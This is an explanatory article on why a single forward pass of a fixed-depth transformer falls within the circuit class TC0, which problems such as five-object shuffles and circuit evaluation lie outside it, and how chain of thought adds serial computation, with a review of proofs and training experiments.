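# Problems that fixed-depth networks cannot answer without serial computation

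## What a fixed-depth network is and what makes a computation serial

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention computes a weighted mixture for each position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on what the vectors contain. A small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Running the input through all the layers once is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

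A fixed-depth network has a set number of layers, which its designers choose before training and which stays the same whether the prompt holds ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer prompt puts more positions side by side in every layer, which makes the computation wider but not deeper. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of such limits, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, that the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can perform in a single pass.

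The bound matters most when a model must track something that changes. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write this task as s<sub>t</sub> = f(s<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), where the new state depends on the previous state and the newest input. Information in a transformer flows only upward, so each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the one before it, and a long enough series of updates runs out of layers. Errors can appear before that point. In their example, a man takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". They describe experiments by Lepori and colleagues in which a model reached the riverside meaning only in its deeper layers. The shallower layers at later positions could not use that result, and errors followed in later answers.

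A model can do more serial computation than one forward pass allows by writing tokens. Each token it produces joins the input, and the next forward pass starts again at the bottom layer. Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it answers. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), chain of thought is the only way information from late layers of a standard transformer can get back to early ones. Writing a hundred tokens of it gives the model a hundred further passes, each of which can build on the ones before.

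A model can answer immediately or write before it answers. Which questions require steps done one after another at answering time, and how would we know?

### Total work and serial depth

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. One person has to do them one after another, but four people can finish in three rounds by adding four pairs, then the two pairs of results, then the last two sums. The serial depth of a computation is the length of the longest sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. When four people share the work, they still do seven additions, but the serial depth is three. With eight people, adding sixteen numbers would take only one more round.

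Another task uses a table of a hundred numbered cells, each holding the number of some cell in the table. The task is to start at cell 1, jump to the cell whose number it holds, and continue this way for eight jumps. The obvious method takes eight lookups, about as much work as the sum. Nobody can make a jump before knowing where the previous one landed, so helpers can't speed this up, and the method has a serial depth of eight.

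Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call the first kind of work wide and the second deep, and illustrate the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill many blanks independently. In a hard one each blank depends on others. A batch of easy puzzles may cost as much computation in total as a single hard one, yet extra processors speed up only the batch. (This is an illustration and no theorem: nobody has to solve a Sudoku by the method that a person would use.)

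The pointer example shows why that caution is needed. Suppose a hundred helpers each take one cell and work out where two jumps from it lead. They use the new table to find where four jumps lead in a second round, and where eight lead in a third. A single lookup at cell 1 then gives the answer. The helpers have done about 300 lookups instead of eight, but in only three rounds, and 1,024 jumps would take them only ten rounds. The problem therefore doesn't require eight serial steps, even though following the pointers one at a time does. Something similar happens inside transformers. Mozer and colleagues note that when the update rule f has a suitable form, a whole series of updates collapses into one function that a single layer can compute. To show that a problem is serial, one has to rule out every shortcut of feasible size, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

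Attention sums over all positions in the prompt, so a strict count of steps grows slowly with prompt length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every operation on two numbers as one step and calculate upper bounds on the depth of Gemma 3, a family of Google models. For the smallest model they analyse, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the prompt adds only eight steps, and the total is 4,490 at the longest input the model accepts. For the largest model, it is 11,662. These figures are upper bounds because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps.

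### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists make this precise with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate takes bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way from an input to the output. With one processor for every gate, the running time would be proportional to the depth, regardless of the circuit's size.

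A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The classes below describe how size and depth grow with n, not how large or deep the circuit is at any single n. Size must be limited, because otherwise a shallow circuit could solve any problem with a table of the right answers to all 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs. The limit is usually polynomial, meaning that the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>.

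| Class | Problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Those that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can solve, with AND and OR gates over any number of inputs | Adding two whole numbers |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates as well; a majority gate gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1 | Multiplying two whole numbers; sorting |
| NC1 | Those that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n | Evaluating a logical formula |
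| P | Those that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time | Finding the output of a given circuit |
| NP | Yes-or-no problems in which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Deciding whether a social network contains k people who are all friends with one another |

TC0 is the most relevant class for transformers because a single forward pass falls within it under realistic assumptions about numerical precision. A majority gate counts all its inputs in one step, much as attention mixes all positions. With such gates, the small logarithmic term in the Gemma figures disappears.

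A problem in P is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in P, if every other problem in P can be translated into it by an efficient, highly parallel procedure. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore provide one for every problem in P, which few theorists think possible. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a circuit given a diagram of its gates and the input bits. Each gate takes little time to evaluate, but nobody has found a general way to avoid evaluating them in order. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

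Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if polynomial-size circuits can solve it with a depth no greater than some fixed power of log n. They count a problem in P as inherently serial if it has no such circuits. This is a stricter standard than needing more than constant depth, which is enough to put a problem beyond a fixed-depth network. A depth of log n is about 20 for an input of a million bits, which is excellent for parallel computing, but it still grows with the input. If NC1 is larger than TC0, as most theorists suspect, some problems that parallelise very well are still beyond a single pass once inputs are long enough.

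The classes contain one another in the order AC0 ⊂ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P ⊆ NP, provided that some simple procedure generates the circuit for each input length. Mathematicians proved that the first two differ by showing that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomial size to compute a majority. No one has proved that the classes differ at any later step. The existence of inherently serial problems is also an assumption, as Liu and colleagues state.

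Little has been proved about circuit classes just above AC0. One such class, ACC0, adds gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by some fixed number. Whether ACC0 circuits can compute a majority is still a major open question, according to *Majority and Torus Polynomials* (2026). The recent run of proofs by AI systems has not closed the gap. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than Boolean circuits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not separate the ordinary classes. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he writes that he does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by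 man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post from the week of the VP ≠ VNP proof, thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

### Hard problems need not be serial

A problem can be very hard without being serial. Fortnow's example of an NP problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300, but the groups can all be checked at the same time. A circuit of depth two can do this, with one AND gate per group to test whether all its pairs are friends and one OR gate over all the groups to give the answer. However, the circuit would be enormous, because even 1,000 people form more than 10<sup>260</sup> groups of 300.

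The circuit value problem, by contrast, takes little total work, but no one knows how to do that work in parallel. A longer chain of thought provides the dependent steps that evaluating a circuit requires. It barely helps with a brute-force search through 10<sup>260</sup> groups, where the obstacle is the total amount of computation. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude problems beyond P from their hypothesis, because the exponential amount of computation is the main obstacle there and seriality is secondary.

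Even the running time is less settled than older textbooks suggest. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true, requires exponential time. 3-SAT now has an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than that. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the result does not give a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through n cities, where the best methods still take roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps.

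### Typical inputs and work done in advance

All the classes above concern the worst case, so a circuit family solves a problem only if it is right on every input. Average-case performance is measured over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and it can be very different. Suppose the eighth jump lands on cell 7 in 95 of every 100 pointer tables. A network that always answers "7" is then right 95% of the time without following a single pointer. Yuan and colleagues warn that a network's average error can be small while its worst error stays large. Liu and colleagues concede that even when the general problem is inherently serial, a parallel method may solve most instances that occur in practice, or come close enough to the right answer. Similarly, Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that current tools often solve or approximate practical instances of NP-hard problems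 well. A worst-case theorem therefore cannot determine how well a model will do on the questions people ask, and a high score on those questions does not refute the theorem.

Runtime search generates and compares candidate answers after a question is asked. It can be wide, as with the groups of friends, or partly serial, as in game programs that use what earlier lines of play revealed to choose which line to examine next. Amortisation means doing computation in training so that later questions of the same kind need little. If every question concerns the same pointer table, someone can carry out the serial steps in advance, working out where eight jumps lead from each of the hundred cells, and each answer then takes one lookup.

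That only works for whatever stays the same between questions. When each question comes with a new table, training can prepare a method for following pointers, but the network still has to make the jumps, or take some shortcut through them, when it answers. Many practical problems lie somewhere between these two cases. In chess, the rules are fixed but the position changes, and in protein folding, the physics is fixed but the molecule is new.

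## Why one forward pass is a constant-depth circuit

A forward pass with a fixed number of layers can still be a deep computation if the arithmetic within a layer takes many steps. Early proofs that transformers could carry out any computation relied on numbers with unlimited digits, which can hold an entire text. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that transformers lose this power when the numbers are short. Under their assumptions, a constant-depth circuit can reproduce everything a transformer computes in one pass, so the pass stays within TC0.

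### Short numbers turn arithmetic into table lookup

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the vector at each position, and every intermediate result, uses at most c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt and c is a constant. For a prompt of 65,536 tokens, log<sub>2</sub> n is 16. Sixteen bits can store the address of any one token, so a vector with a few times that many bits can store a few addresses but not the whole prompt.

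A string of c log n bits has only n<sup>c</sup> possible values. That is a polynomial number, so a circuit can contain a complete table of answers for any function of the string. NOT gates supply the opposite of each input bit. For each possible input, one AND gate outputs 1 on that input only. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate collects the AND gates of all the inputs for which that bit should be 1. This circuit has depth three whatever the function is. The product or quotient of two 16-bit numbers needs a table of 65,536<sup>2</sup> rows, or about 4.3 billion. (Two numbers of n bits each would need exponentially many rows, so the trick does not cover the multiplication of long numbers.)

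The circuit needs majority gates for the sums in attention, because each sum has n terms, which together have far too many possible values for a table. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of n bits are 1, and n such gates, one for each k, give the exact count in a single step. Complexity theorists had already used these gates to build constant-depth circuits that add n whole numbers of n bits each. The numbers in a transformer are floating-point, meaning a few leading digits and an exponent, so Merrill and Sabharwal first write each one out in full as a whole number. The exponent is short, so the whole number has only polynomially many bits. The circuit adds these numbers exactly, then keeps only the leading digits of the total.

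One layer then takes five steps:

1. A table gives the attention score for every pair of positions.
2. For each position, a sum adds up the scores.
3. A table divides each score by that total and multiplies the vector at the other position by the result.
4. A sum adds up these weighted vectors.
5. A table does the work of the feedforward network.

Each step runs at the same time for all positions and all attention heads, which are the separate attention computations in a layer. Each table has depth 3. If a sum has depth s, each layer has depth 9 + 2s. Looking up the initial vectors adds 3, so a network of L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. The prompt length n does not appear in this formula, so the depth is constant.

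The circuits in this proof are enormous. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so the table for the feedforward step would have 2<sup>65,536</sup> rows. With a prompt of n = 65,536 tokens, that equals n<sup>4,096</sup>, which still counts as polynomial. But a table can hold any function, so the bound would still hold for a more complex feedforward network. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that every architecture as parallel as the transformer has a similar limit. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, because parallel computation makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text but may also restrict what a model can compute in one pass.

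### What the bound assumes

The proof requires the number of layers to stay fixed as prompts get longer. It also requires that the network not read back its own output, so it does not apply to chain of thought.

The circuits must also be uniform, meaning that a single program with limited resources can generate the circuit for every input length. Without this condition, the circuits could contain answers that no program can compute. For example, the circuit for length n could output whether the nth computer program halts. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by showing that a program can write out the circuit for length n using memory proportional to log n. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), they later tightened this to DLOGTIME uniformity, under which a program can work out any single gate's connections in time proportional to log n.

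*Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result from numbers with c log n bits to numbers with polynomially many bits, still with DLOGTIME-uniform circuits. A transformer would therefore need numbers with more than polynomially many bits to leave TC0 through precision alone.

In practice, precision doesn't grow with the prompt. Models typically use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and round after each addition. The common 16-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2,048 exactly, but not 2,049, so a running total that goes up by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a constant number of bits and this kind of rounding falls within AC0, which cannot compute a majority. The proof treats the running total as a machine with finitely many states. Rounded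 addition preserves order, meaning that if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both and the results are rounded. A machine with this property cannot count in cycles (odd, even, odd, even), and by a classical theorem all such machines are in AC0.

Li and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier argument. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit adds all the terms exactly and rounds once at the end, whereas real hardware rounds throughout. With log n bits and rounding at every step, Li and colleagues could prove the TC0 bound only for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, and left the floating-point case open. They also showed that if vectors may grow polynomially with the length of the prompt and each input length may have its own network, fixed-point transformers with log n bits can solve every problem in TC0, so the bound cannot be tightened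 in that setting.

At ordinary input lengths, TC0 seems to describe how well transformers count better than AC0 does, even though real transformers have constant precision. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers to compute majorities. Some trained on inputs of at most 32 bits still succeeded on inputs of 256. The AC0 limit depends on the count becoming too large for the available precision, and a 16-bit number can count to 256.

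### The earlier result on hard attention

The first proofs of this kind concerned hard attention, a simpler mechanism in which each head copies the vector at the one position with the highest score. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) showed that a hard-attention network cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an even number of 1s, a problem called parity, or check whether the brackets in a long string match.

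To prove this, Hahn fixes a small share of the input bits so that certain positions get the highest scores available. The heads in the bottom layer then select from those positions, whatever the remaining bits are. Each output of the layer now depends on only a few input bits, so Hahn can remove the layer and repeat the argument on the next. With all the layers removed, the network's answer depends on a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the network does no better than chance.

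Hahn's result for ordinary soft attention, which mixes all positions, is weaker. Changing one token shifts the network's final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so on long strings the network can barely distinguish even from odd. It could still answer correctly every time, but by a tiny margin. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a soft-attention transformer by hand that does this. They also showed that layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales vectors, can make its answers arbitrarily confident.

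Hahn explained that a stronger result was hard to get because proving that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas perfectly would separate two complexity classes whose relation has been an open question for decades. Almost every impossibility result that follows from the TC0 bound therefore depends on a conjecture.

### Problems outside TC0

The table also uses the classes L and #P. L contains the problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to log n, and it lies between NC1 and P. #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many sets of values make a formula true. As with P-complete problems and P, if a problem that is complete for a class were in TC0, the whole class would be too.

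| Problem | Question | Complete for | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem of S5 or A5 | What is the combined effect of a list of shuffles of five objects? | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Graph connectivity | Does a path join two given points of a network of two-way links? | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Circuit value | What does a given circuit output on given inputs? | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Horn satisfiability | Can a set of facts and if-then rules all hold together? | P | TC0 ≠ P |
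| Universal context-free recognition | Does a given grammar generate a given sentence? | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfiability | Do any values make a given logical formula true? | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Permanent | What is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column of a number table? | #P | No conjecture needed for DLOGTIME-uniform circuits |

Some of these exclusions are more secure than others. Since NC1 is the smallest of these classes, a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would settle every conjecture in the table. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, a single pass might be able to track shuffles but could still be unable to evaluate circuits. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) extends the shuffle result to typical inputs, but it still has to assume that NC1 is not contained in TC0.

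The permanent is an exception because we can prove, without any conjecture, that no fixed-depth transformer can compute every binary digit of every permanent. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that no DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 circuits compute the permanent, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* places transformers in that class. We learn little about serial computation from this result, however, because the best known methods for the permanent take exponential time even with unlimited serial steps.

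Running a network many times and taking a majority vote doesn't help with connectivity. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the problem of deciding which of two points is connected to a third. If TC0 does not contain L, a majority vote over polynomially many answers, each with only a constant number of written tokens, does hardly better than a coin toss. The vote adds only one majority gate, so the whole computation is still a TC0 circuit.

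### Shuffling five objects

Shuffles are the simplest of the problems in the table. If five cards, A B C D E, lie in a row and every move rotates the whole row by some number of places, the order of the moves doesn't matter. The result depends only on the remainder when the total number of places is divided by five, which a TC0 circuit can compute because it can count. The same approach works for any finite set of moves that commute, since the result depends only on how often each move occurs.

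Now let X swap the cards in the first and second places, and let Y swap those in the second and third. X followed by Y turns A B C D E into B C A D E, but Y followed by X turns it into C A B D E. Both sequences contain one X and one Y, so counting the moves isn't enough to determine the final order.

Order alone doesn't put the problem beyond TC0, though, since X and Y would conflict in the same way with only three cards. What matters is how long the conflict persists. Let P rotate the cards in places 1, 2 and 3, moving each one place to the right and the third back to the start, and let Q do the same in places 3, 4 and 5. Perform P, then Q, then undo P, then undo Q:

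| Move | Cards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| P | C A B D E |
| Q | C A E B D |
| Undo P | A E C B D |
| Undo Q | A E B D C |

B, C and E have changed places, which is again a rotation of three cards. If either P or Q is left out along with its undoing, the other move and its undoing cancel, and the row stays the same. The row therefore changes only if both P and Q take place, so the four moves act as an AND gate.

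The output, like the inputs, is a rotation of three cards, so it can serve as an input to another AND gate built the same way. Undoing a fixed rotation at the end gives a NOT gate, because the cards then return to their places if the rotation took place and end up rotated if it did not. With AND and NOT, a list of shuffles can imitate any circuit. *Word problems and embedding-obstructions in cellular automata groups on groups* (2025) describes this use of three-card rotations as a common way to prove a theorem that David Barrington published in the 1980s.

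Barrington's own construction uses rotations of all five objects. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) gives a version that turns a circuit of depth d with two-input gates into a list of at most 4<sup>d</sup> shuffles. If the circuit outputs true, the combined effect of the shuffles is one particular rotation of the five objects. Otherwise, the objects end up where they started. For a circuit of depth log<sub>2</sub> n, the list has at most n<sup>2</sup> shuffles. Therefore, if constant-depth circuits could combine a list of shuffles into one, they could also solve every problem in NC1, including the evaluation of logical formulas.

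With three cards, the construction fails at the second level. The four-move sequence can produce only rotations of all three cards, and these commute, so applying the sequence to them changes nothing. Four cards allow one more level. Mathematicians call a group solvable if the construction always fails after finitely many levels, and TC0 circuits can handle the word problems of such groups by counting in a few stages. With five cards, the construction can continue through any number of levels. This is true of S5, which contains all 120 shuffles, and already of A5, which contains only the 60 that consist of an even number of swaps.

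Some more familiar tasks can require tracking shuffles of five objects. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes the problem as finding where a ball ends up after a series of swaps, and shows that tracking chess moves, evaluating code and following entities through a text can encode the same structure. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed-depth network cannot do these tasks perfectly at every length. This limit applies to the hardest sequences of moves or instructions, which may be rare in ordinary chess games and stories.

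### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional limit on what soft-attention decoders with several layers can compute. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind today's chatbots, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Previous unconditional limits on soft-attention transformers covered only a single layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), for example, shows that one attention layer fails to apply one function to the result of another when the functions' tables are large enough.

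The bound depends on how much information a position can take in at each layer. If a layer has H attention heads, and each delivers d numbers of p bits, the total is H × d × p bits. Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with published weights, has 28 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, so a position can take in 57,344 bits at each layer.

The task is a chain of lookups in L tables. The network uses the number from each lookup, together with another number from the query at the end of the prompt, to find the right entry in the next table. The prompt lists the tables in reverse, so the one needed last comes first, and it is also by far the largest. When the network processes that table, it has no information about the query or the other tables, which come later in the prompt, so it can't determine which entry will be needed. It also can't compress the whole table into a short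 summary.

Chen and colleagues model the network as a game in which each player holds one part of the prompt. The players exchange messages for L rounds, one for each layer, and in every round a player receives a limited number of bits from those earlier in the prompt. The proof shows that after each round, many versions of the tables not yet used would have produced the same messages. At the end, at least two versions of the final table remain that require different answers, and the player who must answer cannot tell them apart.

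In this way they show that an L-layer decoder fails at a chain of L lookups whenever H × d × p ≤ n<sup>1/2<sup>4L</sup></sup>. A network with one more layer solves the task with few parameters, and so does a one-layer network that writes out each step. An encoder, in which each position can also use later positions, needs only about log L layers. This resembles the pointer-table shortcut, where helpers combined jumps in pairs.

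The proof relies on information flowing only forwards through the prompt. Chen and colleagues explain that a comparable bound for encoders, where information flows both ways, would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits. Simulating even one attention layer takes a threshold circuit with at least about n<sup>2</sup> wires, while the best lower bounds for constant-depth threshold circuits barely exceed n wires. Their game avoids this obstacle by relying on the one-way flow, which is also why the result does not carry over to TC0.

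The bound also applies only to extremely long prompts. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated the prompt length at which it first guarantees failure for real models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, that length is about 10<sup>10<sup>34.4</sup></sup> tokens. This is mainly because of the layer count, but even for a two-layer network with the same 57,344 bits, the length would be about 10<sup>1,218</sup> tokens. The theorem proves that each layer can matter, but it doesn't directly apply to any prompt that a person could write.

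Other researchers have adapted the method to other architectures. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) covers models that combine full attention with linear attention, a cheaper variant. A model with L − 1 full-attention layers cannot make up for the lack of an Lth, even with 2<sup>3L<sup>2</sup></sup> linear layers after each one. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a related limit for state-space models, which read a text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary. The paper cautions that this limit extends to another multi-step task only if one can translate the lookup chain into that task without reordering the input or using many more resources.

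### Growing inputs and worst cases

The TC0 bound rules out only a fixed-depth network that is correct on every input of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers may easily solve the excluded problems when the input length n is small. A model that failed on one sequence of shuffles in a billion would still count as unable to solve the problem.

Training may not find a solution to a task even if the task is in TC0. Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on each of 19 tasks, with inputs of size 8 to 256. Seventeen of the tasks are in TC0, and the network learned eight of them. On parity it could not even fit its training examples, although Chiang and Cholak had shown that a suitable network exists. It also failed on the two tasks that are probably outside TC0, connectivity in graphs with one-way links and in graphs with two-way links. Those two failures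 are weak evidence for a depth limit, because the network also failed to learn whether a given link appears in a graph's list of links, which needs no chain of steps.

The bound also doesn't show how fast the number of layers must grow with the number of reasoning steps. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that arguments of this kind cannot determine that rate because lower bounds for TC0 are so hard to prove. Even a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 might not show whether a 60-layer model should start to fail at 50 shuffles or at 50 million.

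## How writing out intermediate steps removes the limit

The TC0 bound no longer applies once a model writes tokens and reads them back. A written token can depend on a result that only the last layer produced, and every layer can work on that result in the next pass. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. Liu and colleagues calculate that a 96-layer model reads a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps, one per layer, but takes 3,145,728 to write one of that length.

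A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits of information, while the vector it is computed from contains thousands of numbers. Even so, a few bits per pass are enough to carry out any computation in P if the chain is long enough.

### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can evaluate a circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens. For example, a circuit might have two input bits, a NOT gate that negates the first, and an AND gate that combines the result with the second. The values are numbered so that each gate comes after the values it needs, which makes the inputs 1 and 2, the NOT gate 3 and the AND gate 4. The position encodings, fixed vectors that mark each place in the sequence, contain the wiring. The encoding at place 2 specifies that the next value is the negation of value 1, and the encoding at place 3 specifies that the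 next is the AND of values 2 and 3. In each pass, attention fetches the bits that the next gate needs, the feedforward network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as a token. For the inputs 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

The depth of the circuit doesn't matter, because the network computes each gate in a separate pass. The number of layers and the numerical precision can stay constant. Only the vectors have to grow, in proportion to log n, so that they can hold the gate numbers. Since the circuit is built into the network, each input length may need a different network. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

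### How much each chain length adds

A single network can handle inputs of any length if it simulates a program instead of a circuit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows this for Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a program. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time, and each token the network writes records one move of the machine.

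The hard part of simulating a Turing machine is finding the last token that recorded a change to the current cell, which the network needs in order to know what the cell now contains. The network can compute the machine's position by averaging all earlier moves, but at step i this average is the position divided by i, so the same cell gives a different number at every step. Merrill and Sabharwal cancel the division with layer normalisation, which lets attention match the current cell to earlier visits, so t tokens can reproduce t steps of the machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can take roughly t<sup>2</sup> + n<sup>2</sup> steps to simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones.

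| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the model can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC0 | Sorting |
| About log n | Nothing outside L | No known problem for which these tokens help |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide, and nothing that needs much more than n<sup>2</sup> steps | Word problem of S5 |
| About n<sup>2</sup> | Everything that a Turing machine can decide in n<sup>2</sup> steps | Connectivity in a graph with one-way links |
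| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P | Circuit value |

A chain of about log n tokens, or 16 for a prompt of 65,536, adds almost nothing to what the network can compute. As Li and colleagues explain, a circuit can check every possible chain at once and select the one in which each token is what the network would have written. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 65,536 possible chains of 16 tokens. Checking them all takes more gates but only constant extra depth, so in their fixed-point setting the model stays within TC0.

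Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume a slightly modified layer normalisation and an idealised form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Their upper limits on what a chain can do hold without these assumptions.

The claim that a linear chain beats no chain on the S5 problem still depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. But in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved without any conjecture that about n<sup>1.01</sup> tokens solve problems that n tokens cannot, and similarly for longer chains. They start from a classical theorem that programs with sufficiently more time can solve more problems. Translating chains into programs and back adds so much overhead that this theorem alone shows only that t<sup>9</sup> tokens are better than t. To narrow the gap, they add blank symbols to the input, which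 makes the same chain shorter relative to the input. If a slightly longer chain never helped, repeating this step would show that t<sup>9</sup> tokens are no better than t, which contradicts the weaker result. The method requires chains at least as long as the input, and it doesn't identify a practical task that needs the extra tokens.

In these theorems, the model always writes the same token after the same text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that real systems often choose the next token partly at random. Errors are also more likely in a long chain. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each of 1,000 steps right and never corrects a mistake, the whole chain is right only about 37% of the time.

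### Training with and without a chain

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers of various depths from scratch on four tasks:

- Adding a list of numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7 (or by 2).
- Combining a list of random shuffles of five objects.
- Squaring a number repeatedly and giving the remainder after division by a prime below 1,000.
- Evaluating a random circuit.

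The chain consisted of the intermediate results, such as the arrangement after each shuffle. Each network trained for a million steps on batches of 64 new examples. In one condition it learned to give only the answer, and in another to write the chain first. A chain also supplies more training signal. To control for this, in a third condition the network learned to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions, but didn't write them down and read them back.

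For the shuffles, accuracy without a written chain mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one of five places. With a chain, networks with few layers solved the task. A chain also gave much higher accuracy than both other conditions on circuits and repeated squaring, especially in shallow networks, and a single layer was enough for squaring. Addition with remainders is in TC0, and shallow networks trained on the intermediate results could do it without a chain at moderate lengths, though a chain still helped on long lists.

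The squaring result is weaker evidence for a depth limit than it looks. Repeated squaring modulo a fixed small prime soon enters a cycle, so a network could count the squarings and look up the answer in a table. The networks failed to learn this shortcut. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the conditions under which cryptographers believe the problem is serial. The networks' failures on shuffles and circuits, however, match what the theory predicts if the usual conjectures hold.

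### The minimum number of tokens

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a much shorter chain is not enough for several tasks if each attention head copies from only one position.

| Task | Tokens required, up to a constant factor | Tokens known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N, for the whole product |
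| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Reachability in a graph with E one-way links between V points | E log V | E log V |

The proof extends Hahn's method, which fixes some of the input bits so that each vector in the network depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. Each token the model writes then also depends on only a constant number of them. Fixing those bits for each token in turn determines the whole chain, including the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the input bits are still free, but none of them can change the answer. A chain this short therefore cannot compute parity, because flipping any input bit changes the parity.

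The method also shows that any task a finite-state machine can do either needs no chain, because it is in AC0, or needs a chain whose length grows in proportion to the length of the input.

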